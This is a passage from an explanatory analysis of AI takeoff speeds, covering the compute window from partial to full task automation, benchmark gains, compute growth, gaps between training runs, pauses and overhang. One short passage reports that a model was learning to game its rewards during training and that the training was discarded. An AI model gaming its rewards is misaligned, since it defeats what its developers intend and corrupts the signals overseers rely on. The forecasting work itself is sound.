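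The weight of each task also depends on the year chosen. Davidson weights tasks by what people earned for them in 2020, but by then software had already lowered the market value of tasks like translation. The reviewer suggests repeating the analysis with earnings from 2000 or 2010. Work that AI learned early would then count for more, so the 20% mark would come sooner and the window would look wider.

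The reviewer thinks the model may understate the window but does not conclude that takeoff will be slow. The reviewer sees a good chance that some algorithmic trick will take AI past the finish line much sooner than any such model can show.

### What later models show

Another method is to compare how much a model improves per OOM of effective compute with the differences between people. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, measures this in standard deviations of human performance. On a bell curve, one standard deviation takes someone from the middle to about the 84th percentile, and two to about the 98th.

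On exams with known human results, GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 by 1.2 standard deviations on the LSAT, 1.0 on GRE math, 1.4 on GRE verbal, and only 0.5 on the SAT. GPT-4 had perhaps 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved on the previous model by about one standard deviation in competitive programming and on a mathematics contest, and each probably used about ten times as much compute as its predecessor in the reasoning stage of training. From these results, Redwood Research estimates a gain of about one standard deviation per OOM, with large error bars.

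One standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, so IQ 70 and IQ 125 are 3.7 standard deviations apart. At this rate of one standard deviation per OOM, the window between them is 3.7 OOMs wide, compared with 1 OOM in Davidson's calculation from brain size. From IQ 45 to IQ 155, it is 7.3 OOMs wide instead of 2. Measurements on actual models thus support a wide range within domains, even though they use the same human scale as the brain calculation.

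The range within one profession is also large. Redwood Research considers an AI company whose median employee is 1.5 standard deviations above the average of the wider field and whose best few are 4.5 above it. If each OOM adds one standard deviation, going from the median employee to the best few takes 3 OOMs, or two and a half years at 1.2 OOMs a year.

These exams are well-defined tests with plenty of practice material available to developers, and models may do much worse at the jobs the exams are meant to predict. The post's other estimates are also higher, at 2 to 6 standard deviations per OOM from brain size and 2 to 4 from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program that taught itself by playing. At 4 per OOM, the three standard deviations inside the AI company would take less than one OOM, or about eight months. The abrupt view therefore depends on returns to compute like those of brains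 or Go, but the language models in these comparisons had returns several times smaller.

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* describes the same regularity, in which accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute, so steady gains require exponentially more of it. The graphs look smooth and reliable because their horizontal axis is in OOMs. If that relation held at the top of the human range, the last improvements before expert level would each require about as many OOMs of compute as earlier improvements.

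*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* places current AI on Davidson's scale. It keeps his width, with 2 OOMs between AI that can do 1% of tasks and AI that can do 20%, and another 4 OOMs from 20% to 100%. It assumes that the AI of late 2024 had about 10^27 effective FLOP and could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Under these assumptions, full automation takes about 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, nearly 4 OOMs less than Davidson's figure.

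The new figure does not tighten the ceiling on the window, even though it leaves only 5.3 OOMs between the models of 2024 and human level. The update assumed the window's width to get 2 × 10^32, so using that figure to limit the width would be circular. The estimate of 2.5% is also hard to ground in data, as the update acknowledges. The newer calculation therefore moves the whole window closer to the present but does not test its width.

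### How fast models crossed hard benchmarks

Scores on some of the hardest tests have risen quickly from near zero to near the maximum. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an AI research group, the best score in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of problems.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people find fairly easy, rose at a similar pace. The best systems scored a few per cent at its release in March 2025, and in February 2026 Google reported about 85% for Gemini 3 Deep Think. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which has thousands of expert questions from many academic fields, have risen more slowly. The best models got about 9% at its release in January 2025, and the same Gemini system got about 48% without tools.

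The bell-curve model lets us convert these times into widths. FrontierMath Tier 4 scores rose from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, which is 1.4 OOMs at 1.2 OOMs a year. That rise covers 3.6 standard deviations, so the standard deviation of the problems' thresholds is about 0.4 OOMs. If the thresholds of all cognitive tasks were that close together, the stretch from 20% to 99% would be 1.2 OOMs wide and take a year. The table shows the same calculation for the other benchmarks.

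| Benchmark | Rise in best score | Months | OOMs at 1.2 a year | Implied width, 20% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 5% to 97.6% | 14 | 1.4 | 1.2 OOMs |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About 4% to 85% | 11 | 1.1 | 1.2 OOMs |
| Humanity's Last Exam | About 9% to 48% | 13 | 1.3 | 3.2 OOMs |

Two of the three widths lie near the bottom of Davidson's range, which, taken at face value, is good evidence for the abrupt view. But there are several reasons to distrust these widths, and most suggest that the true window is wider.

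Developers try to raise scores on well-known tests. They train models on large numbers of mathematics problems with answers a computer can check, so the compute used for mathematics probably grew much faster than 1.2 OOMs a year. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI's step from o1 to o3 alone took ten times as much compute. If the relevant compute grew by 3 OOMs instead of 1.4 in those 14 months, the implied width more than doubles.

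Test authors also choose problems just beyond current systems. A set like Tier 4 leaves out all the mathematics that AI could already do, and its problems are all hard for similar reasons, so their thresholds are close together. The economy, by contrast, includes everything from checking invoices to running a clinical trial.

The FrontierMath scores also come from different tests. The 5% was on an original set of 50 problems, and the 97.6% was on a set of 43 that Epoch AI published in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A system can match a wrong answer key only by luck, so even a perfect system would be expected to score below 100% on the old set, and the best models of 2025 may have been better than their score.

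A model also scores better when it can spend more computation on each question. Davidson cites a result from OpenAI in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. That is 1.5 OOMs of model size, more than the entire window calculated for FrontierMath. Gemini 3 Deep Think spends much more computation per question than an ordinary chatbot. Some of the rise in scores therefore came from the compute used to run the models, which the conversion ignores.

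Fourteen months is a short time, however many OOMs it represents, and if developers can do the same for any domain they choose, all of them could cross within a year or two. But if fast crossings need targeted effort, general pretraining doesn't lift every domain without special attention, as the argument for an abrupt takeoff assumed. The pace across the whole economy then depends on how many domains developers can target at once and on whether each has problems with checkable answers. The slower rise on Humanity's Last Exam suggests that breadth is still harder to achieve, since the same Gemini system was near the top on the puzzles and only halfway on questions from many fields.

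Composite indices and METR's measurements of task length track the best models over time and do not depend on one subject in this way, but they do not measure what share of paid work lies between two points on the scale.

### Why a narrower window can come later

Davidson finds that, with the compute needed for human-level AI held fixed, a narrower window makes takeoff faster but delays human-level AI. In a narrow window, AI becomes useful enough to speed up AI research only late, so people have to do the research alone for most of the way to human level.

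Let L be the distance in OOMs from today's AI to human level, W the width of the window, s the speed in OOMs a year before AI helps, and f the factor by which AI's help raises the speed inside the window. The time until human level is

A = (L − W) / s + W / (f × s)

Suppose human level is 8 OOMs away and the field advances 0.5 OOMs a year without automation. In Davidson's simulations, automation shortened the time to cross the window by a factor of about 2.5, so f is 2.5. If the window is 4 OOMs wide, the field takes 8 years to reach it and 3.2 years to cross it, so human-level AI arrives after 11.2 years. If the window is 2 OOMs wide, the field takes 12 years to reach it and 1.6 years to cross it, or 13.6 years in total. Halving the width halves the length of the takeoff and delays human-level AI by 2.4 years.

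The result depends on which distance is held fixed. If the distance to the bottom of the window is known, say 4 OOMs, then narrowing the window brings human level closer. In the example, human level would arrive after 9.6 years instead of 11.2, so takeoff would be both faster and earlier. This way of counting becomes more natural as AI approaches the 20% mark, because its position becomes easier to observe. The update to Davidson's model already starts from an estimate of what current AI can do. Its aggressive scenario, in which takeoff comes sooner, uses a window of 4.5 OOMs from 1% to 100% of tasks, compared with 6 in the central scenario.

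Davidson's simulation makes another assumption that affects these dates. Its code divides the gap between 20% and 100% of tasks into seven equal steps and uses the same step size for easier tasks, which puts the 5% mark two and a half steps below the 20% mark. That distance is 1.4 OOMs if the gap is 4 OOMs, and 2.5 OOMs if the gap is 7 OOMs.

Someone who learned only that the hardest tasks need 3 OOMs more compute than expected would raise the requirement for human level from 10^36 to 10^39 and the gap from 4 OOMs to 7. In the simulation, investors would then "wake up", which is set to happen at 6% of tasks, about two and a half years sooner, although no easy task has become easier. The model's dates therefore partly reflect how it spaces its thresholds.

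The trade-off also assumes that nothing else changes with the window's width. A shortage of good training data could make the last tasks hard to automate, which would widen the window (raising W), and could also make AI less helpful to researchers on those tasks (lowering f). If f fell to 1, a wider window would not bring human-level AI any sooner, and if the shortage also raised the compute needed to reach human level, human-level AI would arrive later.

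The trade-off still makes it somewhat harder to argue that human-level AI will arrive both soon and abruptly, because that argument depends on a low compute requirement. When Davidson reran his simulations with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033, and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7.

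## How fast effective compute grows

In the worked examples, we assumed that effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year. We can check this by adding up the growth rates, in OOMs, of spending, chip performance per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, which researchers have measured separately.

### Spending and chips

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The cost of a training run rises 3.5x a year (0.54 OOMs), and chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49x a year since 2023 (0.17 OOMs). Together these account for the whole increase, with higher spending contributing about three-quarters of it in OOMs.

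Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x a year for this growth, or 0.6 to 0.8 OOMs, and finds growth of 4.4x a year going back to 2010. Estimates for short periods are much less certain. For 2022 to 2024, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x and notes that most figures for the largest recent runs are informal estimates.

Spending on compute had not slowed by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These sums also cover experiments and serving customers, so they measure what a developer could spend on a training run, and only indirectly what it does spend on one.

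### Algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure because nobody observes it directly. Researchers usually estimate how much less compute a model needs each year to reach the same score.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on a single capability scale using the models' results on 38 benchmarks. To estimate how much compute alone raises ability, they compared models of different sizes within one family, such as Meta's LLaMA 2, where the training recipe stays the same. They then subtracted compute's contribution from the rise in the best models' ability and credited the rest to algorithms. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of six each year.

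The comparison within model families is the weak step, since only three families had enough data. LLaMA 2 implies algorithmic progress of 4x a year, and LLaMA 3.1 implies 20x. The less extra compute seems to improve ability, the more of the past improvement the method attributes to algorithms. The full range is from 1x, which means no progress, to 50x.

Other methods give lower figures. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) separates the effects of compute, release date and developer on how 809 models scored on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Improvements shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by 7.5x between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5x a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a fixed score fell 5x to 10x a year. It attributes about 3x a year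 to algorithms, after limiting the data to open models to remove the effects of competition on prices and dividing out the gains from cheaper hardware.

The most recent estimate, from October 2026, is 2.5x a year, with a range of about 1.5x to 7.5x. It comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which pools four sources. Its main source also infers efficiency from the prices of open models, so the result does not independently confirm the 3x estimate.

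MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure, but it estimates how fast the compute needed to match an already achieved ability is falling. Its author expects about 20× over the following year. Catching up is easier than being first, partly because later developers can learn from the original model. The time needed to cross the compute window depends on progress at the frontier, so these figures do not apply to it.

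| Source | Fall in compute needed, per year | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 6x (1x to 50x) | 0.8 (0 to 1.7) |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5x | 0.5 |
| *The Price of Progress* | About 3x | 0.5 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5x (1.5x to 7.5x) | 0.4 (0.2 to 0.9) |
| MIRI, catching up only | 20x (2x to 200x) | 1.3 (0.3 to 2.3) |

### A central speed and two others

With 0.7 OOMs a year from physical compute and 0.5 from algorithms, effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year, the figure used in the worked examples. Using Ho and colleagues' estimate of 6x a year for algorithms would raise the total to 1.5. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines similar inputs, including 1.5x a year from better hardware and 2.5x from investment, and arrives at what it calls a conservative 10x a year, or 1 OOM.

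Combining the low ends of Epoch AI's interval (4x) and Tadepalli's range (1.5x) gives growth of 0.8 OOMs a year, and combining the high ends gives 1.7. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a total close to the high figure, more than 30x a year or about 1.5 OOMs, which includes a further 3x a year for improvements made after pretraining. That 3x is an informal estimate from Anthropic.

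| Speed, in OOMs a year | 1-OOM window | 2-OOM window | 4-OOM window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (low) | 15 months | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 1.2 (central) | 10 months | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 1.7 (high) | 7 months | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |

The speeds differ by a factor of about two, while Davidson's plausible widths differ by a factor of eight. So if recent growth continues, uncertainty about the width of the window matters much more than uncertainty about recent growth.

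### How steady the growth has been

Training compute has grown smoothly over the long run, even though its components have grown unevenly. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. New AI computing power sold each quarter grew about 6x in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and has grown about 2.5x a year since.

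Ability has not risen at a constant rate either. Ho and colleagues find a break in April 2024, when the best models' annual gain on their scale rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units. Using their average figure for how much ability rises with compute, those gains correspond to about 0.9 OOMs of effective compute a year before the break and 1.8 after it. Their test is unreliable, since it detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. But Epoch AI's capability index also shows faster progress with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. The high case may therefore describe the past two years better than the central one.

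Some of that extra speed did not come from larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing 5x a year, but the largest models were not always the best, and most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute.

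### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

GPT-5 could perform better with less compute because developers had found a productive new way to use compute after pretraining. They train the pretrained model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Before September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. Epoch AI reports that, with the new methods, tripling the compute used after pretraining helps at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. The same methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance.

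Suppose a developer starts with 1% of its training compute in this second stage and multiplies it by ten every four months, a rate that Epoch AI cites. After eight months, the second stage is as large as pretraining. Total training compute has only doubled, but if Epoch AI's comparison holds throughout, the model has gained as much as it would from 2 OOMs of extra pretraining. Nearly all of this gain counts as better algorithms when measured in effective compute.

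These gains run out quickly. Once the second stage takes up a large part of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget. Epoch AI expected in September 2025 that the second stage would reach that point within about a year, and named a shortage of good training problems as another possible obstacle. So the growth of the past two years may include a one-time gain that will not recur during the window, unless developers find another ingredient to scale up that still uses little of the budget.

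Longer thinking is another problem for the measure. The extra computation a reasoning model uses for each answer is not part of the training run, so when it raises a benchmark score, the usual methods again attribute the gain to better algorithms. Tadepalli separates training efficiency from the efficiency of running a model because the latter determines how much work a given stock of chips can do.

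It is also unclear which compute counts as part of a training run. A large model can write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute that went into the larger. Any estimate of x, the logarithm of effective compute in the largest run, therefore depends on what is counted. Someone who counts only pretraining and someone who counts everything could disagree by an OOM or more about where the field is in the window.

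### The surge that Davidson calls "wake-up"

In Davidson's toy model, the share of the world's AI chips that goes to the largest training run rises quickly after "wake-up" and then stops at a cap. He describes the rise as about threefold a year, although the model's continuous growth rate of 72% works out to about twofold a year. In 2023 he thought the share could still grow by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude, and that only 1 to 2 of those would remain by 2030.

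The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the largest runs grow 5x a year, their share of that stock is rising by about 1.7x a year, so the ordinary 5x trend already includes part of the surge.

Training runs still have room to grow by using a larger share of existing chips. The largest run whose size Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the end of 2025, the world had working chips equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP a second. If chips achieve 40% of their peak in training, a run using a third of that stock for nine months would take roughly 5 × 10^28 FLOP, or 100 times as much as Grok 4. The room for growth is probably less than 100-fold by now, because the largest runs have been growing faster than the stock.

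A developer could make a large step without using a third of the world's chips. The biggest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Under the same assumptions, it could deliver 28 times the compute of Grok 4 in nine months, or about 1.4 OOMs. Developers could also redirect chips from other work. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users.

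If the window is narrow, the ability to concentrate existing chips supports the abrupt view. One developer could take a model across a 1-OOM window this way, through spending alone. The same step covers about a third of a 4-OOM window, and the rest has to come from new chips and better algorithms. The surge also has to happen inside the window to shorten the takeoff. If developers have already concentrated the chips before AI reaches the 20% mark, human-level AI comes sooner, but AI crosses the window at the slower rate that follows.

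### Limits on money, chips and power

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably had less than half. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% between them and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world total.

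Keeping up 4x annual growth beyond that point would require spending to rise about 2.7x a year, with chips improving 1.49x a year per dollar. Total capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

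This limit also gives a reason to doubt the third premise of the argument for an abrupt takeoff, that AI below the window changes little. If the premise is true, investors have to put trillions of dollars into systems that earn little, because of what they expect to come later. They might do so for a while, but the fast growth in compute that makes a crossing short is easier to sustain if the weaker systems are valuable, as Christiano expects. Recent revenue growth fits his view. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

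The physical supply of compute responds slowly to demand. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a crossing shorter than that would have to rely on data centres that already exist or are under construction when it starts. Chips also need fast memory, which only a few companies make in quantity, and a memory shortage would limit the number of finished systems even if there were enough processors.

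Power is a similar constraint. OpenAI's data-centre capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If it kept tripling every year, it would reach about 150 gigawatts at the end of 2029, close to a third of average US electricity use.

Developers have also gained compute by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense. On current trends, developers reach that limit around 2027 (interval 2025 to 2029). If nothing replaced this source of growth, training compute would grow 3.6x a year instead of 5x, or 0.55 OOMs instead of 0.7. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, but they would then reach the other limits on compute growth sooner.

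### Whether algorithms would slow down too

If algorithms improved independently of compute, a chip shortage would not slow their gains of 0.5 OOMs a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this independence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed later innovations one by one from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. The innovations they tested this way gave less than a tenfold gain in total, whereas an earlier estimate held that algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

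Most of the rest seems to come from innovations that help more at larger scale. The main one is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the LSTM. In their experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that as compute grows, one old invention keeps extending its lead over the design it replaced, and an observer can mistake the growing lead for a series of new inventions.

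Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the algorithmic gains they can reconstruct, measured in orders of magnitude, to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and data. That share rests on extrapolating from small models to runs far larger than any they tested. If it is right, slower growth in compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress, and a surge in compute would bring larger gains from existing algorithms.

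*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models the extreme case, in which better algorithms raise ability only as long as there is enough training compute to make use of them. If compute stops growing, ability eventually stops growing too, however good the algorithms become. But the paper also offers another interpretation of the evidence. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because compute was growing, and with a fixed supply they might look for methods that suit it better. Measurements from a period of rapid compute growth cannot show which interpretation is right.

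### What a slowdown does to the crossing

The effect of a slowdown depends on its depth and on when it starts. The table uses a 4-OOM window in which growth slows either before the crossing begins or two years into it, when developers have covered 2.4 OOMs at the central speed. In the last row, 88% of algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, following the estimate of Gundlach and colleagues.

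| What happens to growth | Speed, in OOMs a year | Crossing if it slows beforehand | Crossing if it slows after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present trend continues | 1.2 | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| The largest run grows only as fast as chip sales (2.5x a year) | 0.9 | 4.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Spending stops rising, and only chips and algorithms improve | 0.67 | 6 years | 4.4 years |
| The same, and algorithms slow as well | 0.34 | 12 years | 6.7 years |

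A moderate slowdown lengthens the crossing by about a year at most, while the most severe one more than triples it. Mertens and colleagues expect a slowdown to have a marked effect because they attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to compute.

The same slowdowns add less time to the crossing of a narrow window. A 1-OOM window takes 10 months on the present trend and less than three years in the worst row. A slowdown may also come too late to affect the crossing. If AI reaches the bottom of a 1-OOM window in 2027, the crossing ends before limits on money and chips take hold. If AI gets there in 2031, the crossing probably starts after the present rate of growth has ended, unless revenue from AI has by then paid for a much larger supply of chips.

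## Gaps between training runs and pauses in training

A developer gets a new model only when a training run ends, so the best available model improves in steps even while effective compute grows smoothly. Christiano's reply depends on there being systems partway through the window, so the size of those steps matters to it as well as how long the crossing takes.

### How many systems land in the window

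Let Δ be the time in years between one frontier run and the next, and s the growth of effective compute in OOMs a year. Each new system then has sΔ OOMs more effective compute than its predecessor, and a window of width W holds on average

N = W / (sΔ)

systems. At 1.2 OOMs a year, systems a year apart differ by 1.2 OOMs, so a 1-OOM window catches 0.83 of them on average. That means an 83% chance that one system lands inside and a 17% chance that developers step right over the window. With runs two months apart, the step is 0.2 OOMs and the window catches five systems.

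Those chances assume evenly spaced runs. If runs end at random times with the same average spacing, the chance that none ends in the window is e^(−N), which is 43% for yearly runs and under 1% for runs every two months.

The next table also uses the bell curve of task thresholds. Its last two columns show the largest rise from one system to the next in the share of cognitive tasks AI can do. A σ of 1.3 OOMs corresponds to Davidson's best guess for the width of the gap, and a σ of 0.5 OOMs corresponds to a narrow window.

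| Time between runs | Step, in OOMs | Systems in a 1-OOM window | Systems in a 4-OOM window | Largest rise, σ = 0.5 | Largest rise, σ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 77 points | 36 points |
| 6 months | 0.6 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 45 points | 18 points |
| 2 months | 0.2 | 5 | 20 | 16 points | 6 points |

If training runs are a year apart and AI reaches human level on most tasks within a narrow range of compute, one release could take it from human level on 12% of tasks to 88%, even though compute grew at a steady rate. Faster compute growth makes the jump larger unless runs also come more often, because the jump depends on the growth rate (s) times the time between runs (Δ).

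When several developers are at about the same level, everyone else sees smaller steps in capability. If five companies each finish one frontier run a year, on evenly spread dates, a new system appears about every two and a half months. A company a year behind the leader doesn't make the steps smaller, because its model reaches each level of capability only after the leader has passed it.

Epoch AI counted 17 changes in which company had the leading published model between February 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven weeks. A 1-OOM window would include about six models that took the lead if compute grew at 1.2 OOMs a year, and about four at 1.8 OOMs a year, the rate that Ho and colleagues' figures imply after April 2024. The count leaves out models that extended the leader's own lead, so the actual steps were probably smaller. On this evidence, the field as a whole is much closer to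 the bottom row of the table than to the top.

But a new model need not come from a new large pretraining run. In November 2026 OpenAI published scores for how well its models predict the next piece of text in a fixed sample of the company's own code. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, where lower is better. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 and scored about the same. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was very large.

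OpenAI's models came out a few months apart and improved mostly through later training and longer reasoning, while its pretraining, apart from GPT-4.5, hardly improved for almost three years. That long gap is a problem for Christiano's side. If big improvements in pretraining are rare, models may improve in many subjects at once, in jumps, and reinforcement learning may fill the gaps only in the subjects that developers choose to train on. The measure is uncertain, though. OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of data for the test, and the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the graph is an artefact.

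### Models that stay inside a company

Developers see smaller steps than their customers do, because they can test a model before its training ends. Halfway through a run, a model has used only 0.3 OOMs less compute than it will by the end. Developers do watch models during training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards.

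A constant delay between training and release does not make progress look any less smooth to outsiders. Suppose a company finishes a better model every two months and releases each one seven months later, which is how long OpenAI held back GPT-4 according to mtslive's *OpenAI paces the frontier*. The public sees the same small steps seven months late and stays about 0.7 OOMs behind the company.

Even if progress inside a company is gradual, the public sees a jump when the company skips models or shortens the delay before release. If it releases only every sixth model, six steps of 0.2 OOMs become one of 1.2. If it releases nothing during the ten months it takes to cross a 1-OOM window, the next release takes its customers from AI of little use to AI that matches professionals.

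OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, held back GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The two releases were eleven weeks apart, or about 0.25 OOMs at the central speed, so skipping one model made little difference.

Longer gaps are now a real possibility. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people who think the power of these systems is growing faster than humans' ability to control them. Business Today's *Stop training new models* reports a claim that the unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones. One option under discussion is to keep future frontier models inside the companies, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has adopted this as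 a general rule.

When one company withholds a model, the public sees a jump only if its rivals are behind or also withholding. If a rival publishes a comparable model three months later, outsiders wait at most three months. The 17 changes of lead suggest that the leading companies are usually close together, but the count covers only published models, so it doesn't show how far apart the unpublished ones are.

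People can also know about a system that they cannot use. A research version of Claude helped the mathematician Levent Alpöge produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and communities around the proof-checking software Lean reported that they had verified it. OpenAI's new pretraining measure also lets outsiders see something of an internal model beyond GPT-6.2. Such disclosures make a later release less surprising, but they do much less for the economy, because a law firm cannot reorganise its work around a model it has only read about. If companies keep the models in the window to themselves, the third premise of the argument for an abrupt takeoff, that AI below the top of the window changes little, becomes true for everyone outside those companies, however useful the models might have been.

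### Overhang

Overhang is accumulated compute that nobody is yet using for training. It builds up if training stops while companies keep buying chips, and the next run can then be much larger than the last.

Take a company whose supply of training chips grows 5x a year, or 0.7 OOMs. It normally finishes a run every two months, each 0.2 OOMs above the one before. It now finishes a run, stops for a year and then trains on everything it has. If its algorithms kept improving at the usual 0.5 OOMs a year, the next system is 1.2 OOMs above the last, which is six ordinary steps at once. If its algorithms stood still, the step is 0.7 OOMs, or three and a half ordinary steps. More generally, after a pause of P years the step is

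P × (0.7 + 0.5k),

where k is the fraction of normal algorithmic progress that continues during the pause.

If k is 1, the pause doesn't delay human-level AI. The company ends the year with the effective compute it would have had without the pause, but it has stayed at the old level all year and skipped five intermediate systems. A pause just below a 1-OOM window could therefore leave no systems inside that window. If k is 0, the company ends the year 0.5 OOMs behind its old path, so at the central speed a twelve-month pause delays human-level AI by five months.

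If the company's chips grew only as fast as the world's stock, which roughly tripled in 2025, a year's pause would add 0.5 OOMs from chips instead of 0.7. Overhang can exist without a pause, since the largest runs still use only a small fraction of existing chips.

The online post *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* uses "hardware overhang" for a related situation, in which hardware is plentiful when the first human-level AI appears. The hardware's owners can then easily copy the AI, run it faster or quickly scale it up, so ability could jump just after human level even if progress up to that level was gradual. The post contrasts this with a jump up to human level, which would require AI with almost enough compute to be much weaker than AI with enough. A long pause in training could lead to both, since the same idle chips can train a bigger model and then run more copies of it.

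### Whether early scaling avoids a jump

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2023 that reaching AGI early could make the takeoff slower, partly because less unused hardware would have piled up. If developers always make training runs about as large as they can afford, they have no unused compute for a sudden leap, so each model is only a little stronger than the last and people encounter each level of ability in turn. On this view, slowing down while AI is still weak adds months of little value and takes away months close to human level, when safety researchers could study systems much like the dangerous ones.

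The compute arithmetic in Altman's argument is valid, but the argument needs k to be high. A commenter on LessWrong estimates that algorithms matter about as much as hardware, so a six-month pause loses only about three months later on. If hardware contributes 0.7 OOMs a year and algorithms 0.5, the loss is three and a half months. A pause that also stops research on algorithms is therefore more worthwhile than Altman's argument suggests.

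How much research would stop is unclear. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most algorithmic gains depend on scale, a much larger run after a pause would automatically recover some of the missing progress and shorten the delay. The same commenter adds, in support of Altman's position, that researchers who stop improving models also learn less about them, so they would know less about safety when models become dangerously capable than they would have without the pause.

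A company that has not trained a large model for a year also lacks practice. Its engineers have to keep several times as many chips working together as they ever have, and some early attempts may fail. This would make the step smaller but not remove it. If lack of practice wasted half the compute in the first run, the run would lose 0.3 of the 0.7 OOMs that the chips added.

The size of the next run is also a choice. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows this with a simple identity. If compute grows at rate G and a company normally gives a share x₀ of it to research on stronger models, then a company that starts τ months late can use the smaller share

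x₀e^(−Gτ)

and still have exactly as much research compute at each stage as it would have had on time. In Gan's scenario compute quadruples every year, and half of it normally goes to this research. After a year's pause an eighth is enough to follow the original path, a year late and at the original pace. The company can spend the rest on safety research or on customers.

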